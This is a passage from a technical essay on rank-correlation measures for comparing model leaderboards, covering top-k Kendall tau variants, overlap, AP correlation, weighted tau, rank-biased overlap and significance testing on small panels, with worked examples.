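In the first row, each extra model at the bottom of both boards forms a concordant pair with A and another with B. The extra model is tied with C and D on board two, and with E and F on board one. It therefore adds 2 to the numerator of tau-b and 4 to the denominator, which moves tau towards 1/2, the share of the top four that the boards have in common. On a long board, tied-tail tau depends mostly on how many leaders the boards share and hardly at all on the order of those leaders.

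Critchlow's distance for a known panel approaches the same count, and the two are in fact closely related. Both belong to the fixed-set family D + p(T₁ + T₂), where Critchlow's distance has p = 1/2. If U is the number of pairs that are not tied on a given board, which is k(2n − k − 1)/2, then

tied-tail tau = 1 − 2(D + (T₁ + T₂)/4)/U

This is the fixed-set distance with p = 1/4, rescaled. In the example it is 1 − 2 × 7.5/22, or 0.318.

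Van der Geer used a similar calculation, appending the missing items to each list in a tied last place. This is the same as tied-tail tau on the union, so it gives 0.214 for the example boards. For lists of five, it gives −1 when the order is reversed but −0.71 when all five items are replaced. Van der Geer thought replacement should score lower than reversal, and so padded both lists with tied dummy items until each had 2k entries. Reversal then scores 0.43, while replacement still scores −0.71. A final step stretches the scale so that it runs from −1 to 1 again. For the example boards, padding gives 0.318 and stretching then gives 0.211.

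The clearest published use of tied-tail tau is in *The Post-GCN Decade Revisited* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They tested models that learn from networks, such as papers linked by citations, and asked whether the best models depend on a network's curvature, which is typically negative for tree-like networks and positive for tightly clustered ones. They sorted nine datasets into three groups of three by curvature and ranked 12 models on each dataset. The top three models kept their ranks, and the other nine shared one lower rank. Tau between datasets averaged 0.512 within a group and 0.031 across groups. Of the 280 ways to divide the datasets into three groups of three, the grouping by curvature had the largest gap between these two averages.

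Much of the 0.512 comes from one group of three datasets, all citation networks. The same three models lead on all three, and the three tau values calculated from the published accuracies average 0.956. The other six within-group comparisons must then average about 0.29, still well above 0.031.

Tied-tail tau can also differ greatly from the other versions on these citation networks. GraphSAGE, PCNet and HAT are the top three on the dataset Cora, in that order, and the first two swap places on Citeseer. Tied-tail tau is 0.933, because in most of its pairs, one of the three ranks ahead of a model from the tied group on both datasets. Reference-list, other-list, shared-list and union tau are all 0.333, because one of the three pairs among the top models is reversed.

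Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for six graph foundation models, which are trained on several networks before being applied to the test network. Tau was 0.222 within groups and −0.086 across them. The 0.222 is not comparable with the earlier 0.512 because this tau depends on the number of models ranked. Reversing the top three gives 0.8 on a panel of 12 but 0.5 on a panel of six.

Their appendix also has a column headed "Kendall", which gives the agreement between two metrics on the same task. Its values for the 12 models are 0.848, 0.606 and 0.758, which match 5, 13 and 8 discordant pairs out of 66. If the lower nine models were tied, each ranking would have only 30 untied pairs and tau would be a multiple of 1/30, but no multiple of 1/30 rounds to any of these values. The column therefore appears to contain ordinary tau for the full lists.

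### Overlap and Jaccard overlap

Two simpler measures ignore order. If the top-k lists share z models, the top-k overlap is z/k. The Jaccard overlap divides z by the number of distinct models across the two lists, which gives z/(2k − z). Both range from 0 to 1 and always rank comparisons identically, but the Jaccard value is lower unless the lists contain the same models or share none.

Papers use the names inconsistently. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a "Top-50 Accuracy" that is really the Jaccard overlap. Two lists that share 40 of their 50 models score 0.67, which a reader could easily take to mean 33 shared models. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) has the opposite mismatch. It labels a table "Jaccard" but describes the values as the fraction of shared models in the top five or ten. The table also gives the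 share of cases with a value of at least 0.5, which for a top five requires three shared models under plain overlap and four under Jaccard.

Neither measure corrects for chance overlap. Two unrelated orderings of n models have k²/n models in common in their top k, on average. With eight models and k = 4, the average is two, which is also how many the example boards share, so their overlap of "2 of 4" is no evidence of agreement. With 20 models and the same k, the average is 0.8, so two shared models would be more than expected.

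Tau makes this correction if the models inside the top k are also tied with one another. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), which designs payments for people based on how well their reports agree, derives that the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs is nz − k². For the example boards, this is 8 × 2 − 16 = 0.

*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from biomedical tables, avoids most of these ambiguities by reporting tau and top-five overlap separately. It compared its ranking with that of TabArena, a general benchmark, on the 13 models they share. Tau for all 13 was 0.769, which means nine of the 78 pairs were discordant. Both benchmarks had the same five models in their top five, whereas two random rankings would share about two on average.

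### What a report has to state

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, ranked 42 models on 899 questions and repeatedly re-ranked them on random subsets of the questions. They report a "Top-10 Kendall tau" of 0.89 when they kept half the questions, 0.93 with 70% and 0.97 with 90%. In the passage describing the calculation, they say that they recomputed the top-10 ranking and compared it with the full-sample ranking, but they do not say which ranking's top ten they used or how they handled models that entered it.

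Models almost certainly did enter the top ten. Tenth and eleventh place are 0.47 percentage points apart, and Jin and colleagues warn that the test cannot reliably separate models less than about 2 points apart. If only those two models changed places, reference-list and shared-list tau would still be 1, but union tau would be 0.964 and tied-tail tau would be 0.910. A tau of 0.97 could therefore reflect quite different amounts of change, depending on how it was calculated.

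To make such a number reproducible, a report has to state five things.

1. The value of k, together with the size of the panel. Tied-tail tau needs both.
2. Whose top k the calculation keeps: the reference board's, the other board's, the models in both, or the models in either.
3. What happens to absent models. A model that ranks below the cut-off is different from one that has no score. Three of the six graph foundation models ran out of memory on one of Wang and colleagues' datasets. Ranking them last would treat a hardware limit as poor accuracy, and dropping them would leave only three models to compare.
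4. How the calculation treats ties, including ties at the cut-off. In the same study, three models have an accuracy of 61.08% on the dataset Cornell and share third place. If the one called HGNN gets the place, tied-tail tau between Cornell and the dataset Airport is 0.4. If either of the others gets it, tau is 0.1. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of AI judges, handles such cases by reporting the range of results over all the ways to break the tie.
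5. The normalisation, meaning the denominator and the values for identical and opposite lists. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), which compares a model's ranking of possible answers with people's, gives the name "Kendall's tau" to the share of concordant pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes the union of the two lists and puts missing answers in a tied last place. Pairs tied on both sides count as concordant, and pairs tied on one side as discordant. For the example boards this gives 8/15, or 0.533, while tau-b for the same tied lists is 0.214.

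## Measures that weight the top of the list more heavily

Top-weighted measures include every model on the leaderboard instead of cutting it off at k, and they give a pair of models more weight the nearer the pair is to the top.

The classic case for weighting comes from *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008). Yilmaz and colleagues used data from TREC, a long-running exercise in which research groups run their search systems on the same queries and documents. Scoring the systems takes a lot of work because people have to judge which documents are relevant. Depth-1 pooling reduces this work by having people judge only the documents that at least one system ranked first. Yilmaz and colleagues ranked the systems from the eighth TREC using these limited judgments and compared the result with the ranking from the full judgments.

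Tau for all the systems was 0.733, so about 87% of pairs were in the same order. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, where only 14 of the 45 pairs were in the right order. Judging each system's first six documents instead of only the first raised the overall tau to 0.898, but tau among the ten best was still only 0.156. Search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent when tau reaches 0.9, so an evaluation could nearly meet this standard while ordering the best systems little better than chance.

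### AP correlation

Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a coefficient called AP correlation, or tau_AP, after average precision, a common score for search results. It starts from a random experiment. For ordinary tau, the experiment is to pick any two models at random and check whether both boards have them in the same order. For tau_AP, one board serves as the reference and the other is under evaluation, and the pair is chosen differently:

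1. Pick a model at random from the evaluated board, leaving out the one in first place.
2. Pick a second model at random from those above it.
3. Check whether the reference board also has the second model ahead of the first.

Tau_AP is twice the probability of agreement, minus one. Let C(i) be the number of models above rank i on the evaluated board that the reference board also has ahead of the model at rank i. Then

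tau_AP = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

where the sum runs over the ranks from 2 to n. The model in second place has only one model above it, so step 2 always picks that pair. The model in eighth place has seven above it, and step 2 picks each of them one time in seven. A discordant pair therefore has a weight of 1/(i − 1), where i is the rank of the lower of its two models on the evaluated board.

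Yilmaz and colleagues motivate the measure with an example of eight systems whose true order is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. One method ranks them 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and another ranks them 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Both rankings have five discordant pairs relative to the true order, which gives each a tau of 0.643.

In the first ranking, the one system above second place should be below it, so the term for rank 2 is 0/1. Both systems above third place should also be below it, so the term for rank 3 is 0/2. Of the three systems above fourth place, only system 1 belongs there, so the term for rank 4 is 1/3. The terms for ranks 5 to 8 are all 1. The sum is 4.33, so tau_AP is 2 × 4.33/7 − 1, or 0.24. In the second ranking, the terms for ranks 2 to 5 are all 1, and those for ranks 6 to 8 are 4/5, 4/6 and 5/7. The sum is 6.18, so tau_AP is 0.77.

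If the errors are spread evenly over the list, tau_AP equals tau on average. For the depth-1 judgments, tau_AP was 0.609 and tau was 0.733. Reversing both rankings, so that the badly ordered systems came last, left tau unchanged but raised tau_AP to 0.760. Tau_AP was lower than tau for the original rankings, as it should be, but the difference is modest for a ranking that had most of the top ten's pairs backwards. This is because tau_AP still averages over the whole list. On a list of 120 systems, the pairs among the first ten have only 7.6% of the weight in tau_AP, though that is far more than their 0.6% in tau.

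The difference can still determine whether a method passes the 0.9 threshold. In a test on the seventh TREC, Yilmaz and colleagues kept only the relevance judgments for documents found by a single "manual" system, one in which a person had helped with the searching. When they added manual systems to the automatic ones being ranked, tau with the full ranking fell only from 0.956 to 0.954, while tau_AP fell from 0.939 to 0.864. With the manual systems included, the system that ranked first under the reduced judgments was really the 11th best.

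### Tau_AP depends on which board is the reference

For the two example boards, tau_AP is 0.60 if board one is the reference and 0.67 if board two is. The same five pairs are discordant either way, but their weights depend on the ranks on the evaluated board. The pair B-E has a weight of 1/2 on board two, where its lower-ranked model is third, and 1/4 on board one, where its lower-ranked model is fifth.

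The asymmetry can be much larger, and it can undo the purpose of the weighting. On the board B C D E F A G H, the leader A has fallen to sixth. With board one as the reference, A is the lower model in all five discordant pairs, so each pair has a weight of only 1/5. Tau_AP is then 0.71, which is higher than both tau and the 0.60 for board two, where A is still first. If the reference is swapped, the five weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and tau_AP is 0.35. A true leader that drops a long way therefore lowers tau_AP less than one might expect from a top-weighted measure.

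When there is no true ranking, Yilmaz and colleagues suggest computing tau_AP with each ranking as the reference in turn and averaging the two values. This symmetrised tau_AP is 0.64 for board two and 0.53 for the board on which A falls to sixth, which is a more sensible result. It may be the safer choice for leaderboards in general, since usually neither board can be treated as the true ranking.

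The original formula also assumes no ties. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) gives two formulas that allow tied models, one for comparisons with a true ranking and one for comparisons without one.

### Vigna's weighted tau

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, needed a measure for rankings of millions of web pages, most of them tied with others. His weighted tau gives rank r a weight of 1/r, and the weight of a pair is the sum of the weights of its two ranks. Without ties,

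weighted tau = 1 − 2 × (weight of discordant pairs)/(weight of all pairs)

Vigna handles ties as in tau-b, but with weights in place of counts. A model can have different ranks on the two boards, so he computes the coefficient once with each board's ranks and averages the two results.

For eight models, the total weight is 7 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 19.025. With board one's ranks, the pair B-E weighs 1/2 + 1/5, or 0.7, and the five discordant pairs together weigh 2.6, so the coefficient is 1 − 5.2/19.025, or 0.727. With board two's ranks it is 0.678, and the average of the two is 0.702.

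Vigna adds the weights of the two models in a pair because multiplying them gives some large errors very little weight. Suppose the first and last of eight models change places. Multiplying gives that pair a weight of 1 × 1/8, or 0.125, which is less than the 0.167 for the models in second and third place. Adding gives the first and last models 1.125, and the second and third 0.833.

The choice of 1/r is a compromise. Weights that fall off only logarithmically give almost the same values as plain tau. Weights of the form 1/r² have a finite sum however long the list is, so the lower ranks soon have almost no effect. Vigna tested all three on a graph of about four million Wikipedia pages, which he ranked by several measures of importance, including indegree (the number of links to a page) and harmonic centrality (which is higher when other pages are fewer clicks away).

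| Weights | Agreement between indegree and harmonic centrality |
|---|---|
| Equal (plain tau) | 0.62 |
| Logarithmic | 0.63 |
| 1/r | 0.90 |
| 1/r² | 1.00 |

The two top-20 lists were similar but visibly different, so Vigna considers 0.90 the most faithful of the four values. He admits that this is a check by eye. His conclusion also doesn't transfer directly to leaderboards, because the same weighting gives first place a much larger share of the total weight on a short list. That share is about 6% on a list of four million pages, but 37% on a panel of eight models.

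Most people who compute this coefficient probably use SciPy's Python function *weightedtau*. Its default settings follow Vigna's definition and give more weight to items with larger numbers. This works as intended for accuracies, but with ranks, where 1 is best, the worst models get the heaviest weights. For board one and the board on which A falls to sixth, the weighted tau is 0.50 when computed from scores and 0.78 when computed from ranks. The function gives no p-value because the coefficient's distribution for unrelated rankings is unknown.

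### Weights from the cost of a swap

Kumar and Vassilvitskii assign a penalty to swapping two neighbours, and the penalty can vary by position. They average the penalties over the places a model moves, then weight each discordant pair by the product of its two models' averages. If every swap has a penalty of 1, the result is the ordinary Kendall distance.

In their example, the order a b c becomes b c a. Swapping first and second place costs 1, and swapping second and third costs 0.5. Model a moves down two places, at an average cost of 0.75 per place. Models b and c each move up one place, at costs of 1 and 0.5. The discordant pairs are a-b and a-c, and multiplying the costs within each pair gives a distance of 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125. The unweighted distance is 2.

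This approach has the advantage that the costs can come from data. In one version, Kumar and Vassilvitskii set the cost of a swap to the share of clicks that a search result loses by moving down one place. In a week of Yahoo searches from 2009, the first result got 48.8% of clicks, the second 14.6%, and the ninth and tenth 2.7% each. Swapping the top two therefore has a cost of 0.342, and swapping the ninth and tenth has a cost of zero. With these costs, the board on which A falls to sixth is about 12 times as far from board one as board two is, although both have five discordant pairs with board one.

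Other versions use the position weights from a common search metric, or a step function that gives swaps below fifth place zero weight. A model that has not moved gets an average weight of 1 whatever the swap weights are, so it can dominate the distance if it belongs to a discordant pair and the other weights are small fractions, as they are with click rates.

### Rank-biased overlap

Tau_AP and Vigna's weighted tau require both leaderboards to contain the same models. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their members. At every depth, RBO counts the models that both lists have included so far, instead of counting pairs.

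In the notation of Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, the agreement at depth d, written A(d), is the top-d overlap of the two lists. RBO is a weighted average of the agreements:

RBO = (1 − q) × Σ A(d) × q^(d−1)

The sum runs over all depths from 1 up. The parameter q, between 0 and 1, is the persistence. (Most papers call it p, but it is unrelated to the penalty parameter of the top-k Kendall distance.) RBO is the expected agreement at the depth where a reader stops, if the reader starts at first place and, after each place, continues to the next with probability q. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − q), which is 10 for q = 0.9 and 2 for q = 0.5.

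Both example boards rank model A first, so A(1) is 1. The top two models are A and B on one board and A and E on the other, so A(2) is 1/2. A(3), A(4) and A(5) are 2/3, 1/2 and 4/5. The agreement is 1 from depth 6 to the end of the boards, and the calculation uses 1 for all depths beyond that. RBO is 0.88 for q = 0.9 and 0.80 for q = 0.5.

These values look high partly because RBO is 0 only for lists with nothing in common, and two boards with the same eight models always agree fully at depth 8. With q = 0.9, nearly half of the weight is at depth 8 or beyond, so even a complete reversal of the eight models has an RBO of 0.59, and unrelated orderings average 0.71. With q = 0.5, the corresponding figures are 0.04 and 0.25. An RBO of 0.88 on a small panel is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Vigna says that RBO is technically not a correlation index, because such an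 index has to reach its minimum, usually −1, when a list is inverted, and an endless list can't be inverted.

This design lets us bound RBO from the tops of the lists alone. Suppose we know only that the top four models are A B C D in one list and A E B F in the other. RBO is lowest if the lists never have another model in common, and highest if the models missing from each top four appear as early as possible in the rest of that list. With q = 0.5, RBO must be between 0.76 and 0.80, so the top fours almost determine it. With q = 0.9, it can be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.88. An RBO value reported for short lists with a high persistence therefore depends mostly on what is assumed about the unseen ranks.

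If board two ties B and E for second place, the agreement at depth 2 depends on how the tie is handled. Webber and colleagues put both models at rank 2, so the comparison is between A B and A B E. Dividing twice the overlap by the combined length of the lists gives 4/5. For comparisons with a reference ranking, Corsi and Urbano propose averaging over the ways to break the tie. The agreement is 1 when B comes second and 1/2 when E does, so the average is 3/4. They add a third version, similar to tau-b, for comparisons without a reference. They also warn against breaking ties by an item's name or ID, because this puts tied items in the same order on both lists and inflates the similarity.

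### A sharp cut-off or a gradual weight

The table shows how much each measure falls when two adjacent models on board one swap places. Plain tau falls by 0.071 wherever the swap occurs.

| Places swapped | Tau_AP | Vigna's weighted tau | RBO, q = 0.9 | Top-4 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.286 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.250 |
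| 5 and 6 | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0 |

Among swaps of adjacent models, only the one between fourth and fifth place changes the top-4 overlap. The top-k Kendall distance gives that swap the same weight as swaps within the top four, but it also ignores swaps further down. The gradual measures give a drop from fourth to fifth slightly less weight than a drop from third to fourth and slightly more than a drop from fifth to sixth.

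The gradual measures also depend on how far a model falls. If D drops from fourth to eighth and E, F, G and H each move up one place, the top-4 overlap is 3/4, the same as if D had only swapped places with E. With board one as the reference, tau_AP is 0.84 for the drop to eighth and 0.93 for the swap.

A sharp cut-off at rank k makes sense when a decision depends on it. A company that can test only four models in depth will test the fourth and not the fifth, however close their scores are. The result is also easy to understand, as in "three of the four are the same". But few uses of a leaderboard have a natural k, and when the cut-off is arbitrary, a chance swap across it can change the result as much as any other change in the top k's membership. Weights that decrease gradually down the list avoid this problem, but readers can't tell from a weighted tau of 0.70 which models moved.

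### Weights that decide where the evaluation effort goes

A top-weighted measure can also serve as a target when planning an evaluation. Having people grade translations is costly, and usually every model gets the same number of graded translations, including models that are clearly not among the best. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) instead choose which model to grade next based on the results so far.

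To compare methods of choosing, they measured how close each method's ranking was to the ranking from all available grades. They rejected plain tau because it counts every pair equally. In their version, each model has a weight of 1/rank², and each pair is weighted by the product of its two models' weights. They also considered 1/rank and a step function covering only the top one or three models, but preferred the inverse square because it puts a high weight on getting the best model right.

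On a panel of eight, pairs that include the top model have 84% of the total weight, and the pair of first and second alone has 40%. Swapping only those two lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.20. Zouhar and colleagues cite Vigna for the weighted tau, but they multiply the weights of the two models in each pair and use inverse squares of rank, and he argued against both choices. He worried that inverse squares give almost no weight to the tail of a very long list, which is less of a problem when there are about 15 models and the aim is to find the best one.

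The weights also determine how best to divide the grading among the models. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, if all the models' scores are equally noisy, each model's share of the grading should be proportional to the square root of its weight. With weights of 1/rank², each share should therefore be proportional to 1/rank, while equal weights lead to equal shares.

They tested this by replaying 37 translation evaluations from 2023 to 2025, with 290,000 human grades in total. The table gives the average agreement with the final ranking for three methods. The third, upper confidence bound, favours models with high scores so far or few grades.

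| Weights in the measure | Equal effort | Effort in proportion to 1/rank | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank² | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| 1/rank | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 1/√rank | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.906 |
| Step after third place | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| Equal (tau-b) | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Heavier towards the bottom | 0.920 | 0.897 | 0.915 |

Allocating grading effort in proportion to 1/rank does best on the measure it was designed for, clearly beating equal effort. It does slightly worse than equal effort on plain tau and worse still with reversed weights, as expected, because the extra grades for strong models are taken from weak ones. The upper confidence bound method beats equal effort on every measure except the one with reversed weights, so some of the gain at the top is possible without doing worse on plain tau. The organisers of the 2026 round of the same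 translation competition used this kind of dynamic sampling for their human evaluation.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Whoever chooses the weights can often determine the conclusion. The next table compares board one with four other boards. The first of these differs from board one only in the order of the top two models. The other three each have five discordant pairs with board one.

| Measure | B A C D E F G H | A E B F C D G H (board two) | B C D E F A G H | A B C D H G E F |
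|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.929 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Vigna's weighted tau | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.497 | 0.833 |
| Symmetrised tau_AP | 0.714 | 0.636 | 0.531 | 0.774 |
| RBO, q = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.878 | 0.797 | 0.960 |
| RBO, q = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.796 | 0.311 | 0.987 |
| Products of 1/rank² (board one's ranks) | 0.201 | 0.930 | −0.571 | 0.991 |

By tau, a board that swaps the two leaders is much closer to board one than a board that scrambles the bottom four. By Vigna's weighted tau the two are about equally close, and by every other measure in the table the board with the swapped leaders is further away. An author could therefore play down a change of leader by reporting tau, or play it up by reporting inverse squares, and the calculation would be correct either way.

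Yilmaz and colleagues raised this objection against earlier proposals, including the top-k Kendall distance with its penalty parameter. They presented tau_AP as an improvement because its weights follow from a random experiment. That makes the coefficient easier to interpret, but the experiment is still a choice. Comparing a randomly chosen model with a random model below it, instead of above it, would be equally simple and would put the most weight on the bottom of the list. In a set of slides with the same title as his paper, *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2025) concedes "obvious elements of arbitrariness" and defends the 1/r weights on the ground that several earlier proposals converge on them. This convergence suggests that many people find the weights reasonable, but it can't show that they suit a particular use.

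Weighting all pairs equally, as plain Kendall tau does, is also a choice. On a leaderboard of 100 models, 81% of the pairs contain no model from the top ten, so plain tau mostly measures how well two rankings agree on models that few readers will consider. Equal weights are therefore a poor fit for picking a model to use, although they may be right for studying whether two tests measure the same ability across the whole range.

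The objection is therefore not a reason to prefer plain tau, but it is a reason to fix the weights before seeing the results and to derive them from how the ranking will be used, as Kumar and Vassilvitskii did with click rates. Zouhar and colleagues similarly advise people who run evaluations to settle the goal first, express it as weights, and then decide how to allocate effort. Their table is a good model for reporting because it includes the weights under which their method loses.

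Reporting plain tau next to a weighted coefficient also shows readers roughly where the reversals are, without the full rankings. The last three boards in the table all have a tau of 0.643, but Vigna's weighted tau is well below that for the board that lost its leader and well above it for the board with the scrambled bottom half.

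## What can be learned from three, five or ten models

Two leaderboards may share only a handful of models, and some studies test only three or four. Tau can then take only a few values, and a high value is more likely to arise by chance because there are few possible orderings.

### Few pairs, large steps

Reversing one pair lowers tau by 4/(n(n − 1)), where n is the number of models. Three models make three pairs, so tau can only be 1, 0.333, −0.333 or −1. Five models allow 11 values, and ten allow 46.

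If one model falls from first place to last while the others keep their order, its order relative to each of the other n − 1 models reverses, and tau is 1 − 4/n.

| Models | Pairs | Cost of one adjacent swap | Tau if the first model falls to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.044 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.011 | 0.8 |

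A tau of 0.2 looks like near-total disagreement, but on five models a single misplaced model is enough to produce it.

Tau between the two example boards is 0.643 for all eight models, but it varies widely between smaller panels. Of the 56 possible panels of three, 32 have a tau of 1, 18 have 0.333 and six have −0.333. The average over all 56 is again 0.643, because every pair of models appears in the same number of panels. Tau from a small panel picked at random is therefore unbiased, but it can be far from the value for all eight models. Panels of five are little better, with values from 0 (for B, C, D, E and F) to 1. On real benchmarks, the BenchBench study found that tau varied by up to 0.25 between small panels.

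### Counting the orderings

If two leaderboards are unrelated, every ordering of the second is equally likely, whatever the ordering of the first. The probability that chance alone produces a given tau is then the number of orderings with the corresponding number of discordant pairs, divided by n!, the total number of orderings of n models.

We can count these orderings by adding one model at a time. Of the six orderings of three models, one has no discordant pairs, two have one, two have two and one has three. If we add a fourth model that is last on board one, putting it last on board two adds no discordant pairs, and each place higher adds one more, up to three. An ordering of four models with two discordant pairs therefore comes from an ordering of three with two, one or none, so there are 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 such orderings of four models. *MTH 481 Inversions*, a set of Michigan State University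 course notes, proves the rule for any number of models. *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the counts for up to ten.

| Discordant pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 models | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 120 |
| 6 models | 1 | 5 | 14 | 29 | 49 | 71 | 720 |
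| 8 models | 1 | 7 | 27 | 76 | 174 | 343 | 40,320 |

With four models, two unrelated leaderboards agree perfectly 1 time in 24 (4.2%). A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme opposite result, a complete reversal, which doubles the probability to 8.3%. The test can therefore never reject the hypothesis that the leaderboards are unrelated at the usual 5% level, even if their rankings are identical.

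With five models, 5 of the 120 orderings (again 4.2%) have a tau of 0.8 or more. With six, 20 of the 720 (2.8%) have a tau of 0.733 or more. The next table gives the lowest tau that is significant at the 5% level in each test.

| Models | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 1 | none |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.733 | 0.867 |
| 8 | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0.467 | 0.511 |

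The example boards, with a tau of 0.643, only just pass the two-sided test for eight models. Of the 40,320 possible orderings, 628 have five or fewer discordant pairs. That is 1.6%, or 3.1% when equally strong disagreement is also counted. A one-sided test is reasonable for leaderboards, since hardly anyone expects one test of ability to reverse another's ranking, but analysts have to choose it before they see the result.

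Passing either test shows only that the two orderings are related, as they will be for almost any two benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones. Failing does not show that the leaderboards disagree. Four models in the same order on both boards can fail, even though their matching order is weak evidence of agreement.

### How far tau strays from zero by chance

The same one-at-a-time construction gives the variance of tau for unrelated orderings. Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall’s τ*, start from the fact that the j-th model adds between 0 and j − 1 discordant pairs. Each of these j numbers is equally likely, whatever happened with the earlier models. The variance of this contribution is (j² − 1)/12. Summing over all the models gives n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72 as the variance of the Kendall distance. Each discordant pair lowers tau by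 4/(n(n − 1)), so multiplying by the square of this number gives

variance of tau = 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))

For two unrelated orderings, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is 0.41 with five models, 0.25 with ten and 0.16 with 20. About 24% of pairs of unrelated orderings of five models have a tau of at least 0.4, compared with less than 1% for 20 models.

One way to test tau is to divide it by this standard deviation and treat the result as normally distributed. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* recommends this approximation only for more than ten items, and exact tables for four to ten. On the smallest panels, the approximation gives p-values that are too low. When two rankings of four models agree perfectly, it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.042, which would count as significant at the 5% level, but the exact value is 0.083. For five models with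 a tau of 0.8, it gives 0.050, and the exact value is again 0.083.

### Small panels made on purpose

A long leaderboard does not reduce the risk of chance agreement if the measure keeps only the first few models. Reference-list tau with k = 5 compares ten pairs whether the board has eight models or 300. If the boards are unrelated, the reference board's top five appear in random order on the other board, so the probability of each tau value is exactly the same as for a panel of five models. The same is true of other-list tau.

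For the example boards with k = 4, reference-list tau was 1, which would happen 1 time in 24 with unrelated boards. Shared-list tau was also 1, but it was based on only two models, which unrelated boards would rank in the same order half the time.

Jin and colleagues reported top-10 tau values of 0.89, 0.93 and 0.97 for a board of 42 models. If they kept exactly ten models, each value is based on 45 pairs, and the three values correspond to about 2.5, 1.6 and 0.7 reversed pairs. The other 32 models on the board don't make these figures more precise.

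### The top-k distance between unrelated boards

The top-k Kendall distance also has a chance level, but unlike tau's, it isn't zero and it changes with the size of the panel. Suppose two unrelated boards rank the same eight models and k = 4. On either board, the probability that both models in a given pair are in the top four is (4 × 3)/(8 × 7), or 3/14. The probability that exactly one is there is 8/14, and the probability that neither is there is 3/14. Applying the four cases that Fagin and colleagues define to the 28 pairs gives the expected distance.

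1. Both models are on both lists for (3/14)² of the pairs, which is 1.29 pairs on average. Half of these are in opposite order, so they add 0.64.
2. Both models are on one list and exactly one is on the other for 2 × (3/14) × (8/14) of the pairs, or 6.86 pairs. Half of these cost 1, which adds 3.43.
3. Each list contains exactly one of the two models for (8/14)² of the pairs, or 9.14 pairs. Half the time the lists contain different models, at a cost of 1, which adds 4.57. Otherwise they contain the same model and the pair costs nothing.
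4. Both models are on one list and neither is on the other for 2 × (3/14)² of the pairs, or 2.57 pairs. These add 2.57p.

The remaining 8.14 pairs include at least one model that is on neither list, and they add nothing to the distance. The total is 8.64 + 2.57p, or about 8.6 with p = 0 and 9.9 with p = 1/2. The example boards have distances of 5 and 6.

In general, let a be the probability that both models of a pair are in a board's top k, and c the probability that neither is. The expected distance is then

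(n(n − 1)/2) × ((1 − c)²/2 + 2pac)

The first term covers pairs whose order is determined by both lists. A top-k list determines a pair's order if it contains at least one of the two models, which has probability 1 − c. When both lists do so, unrelated boards order the pair differently half the time.

To tell whether 5 is unusually low, we need the distribution of distances as well as the average. With board one's list fixed, there are 1,680 possible top-four lists for the second board, few enough to check them all. With p = 0, 263 of them (16%) give a distance of 5 or less. With p = 1/2, 340 (20%) give a distance of 6 or less. So although the full boards pass the 5% test, the top-four lists alone give little reason to think that the example boards are related, because cutting the boards at four discards most of the evidence.

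The next table gives the average distance for unrelated top-four lists, together with the largest distance that is possible.

| Models on the panel | Average, p = 0 | Largest, p = 0 | Average, p = 1/2 | Largest, p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 13 | 6.9 | 14 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 16 | 9.9 | 22 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 16 | 16.7 | 22 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 16 | 20.9 | 22 |

A distance of 5 is expected by chance on a panel of five models, but would indicate strong agreement on a panel of 100. The chance level therefore depends on n, the number of models in the panel. This hardly mattered for search engines, because unrelated lists drawn from a vast set of pages would almost never overlap, so the distance expected by chance would be close to the maximum.

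### Forced overlap

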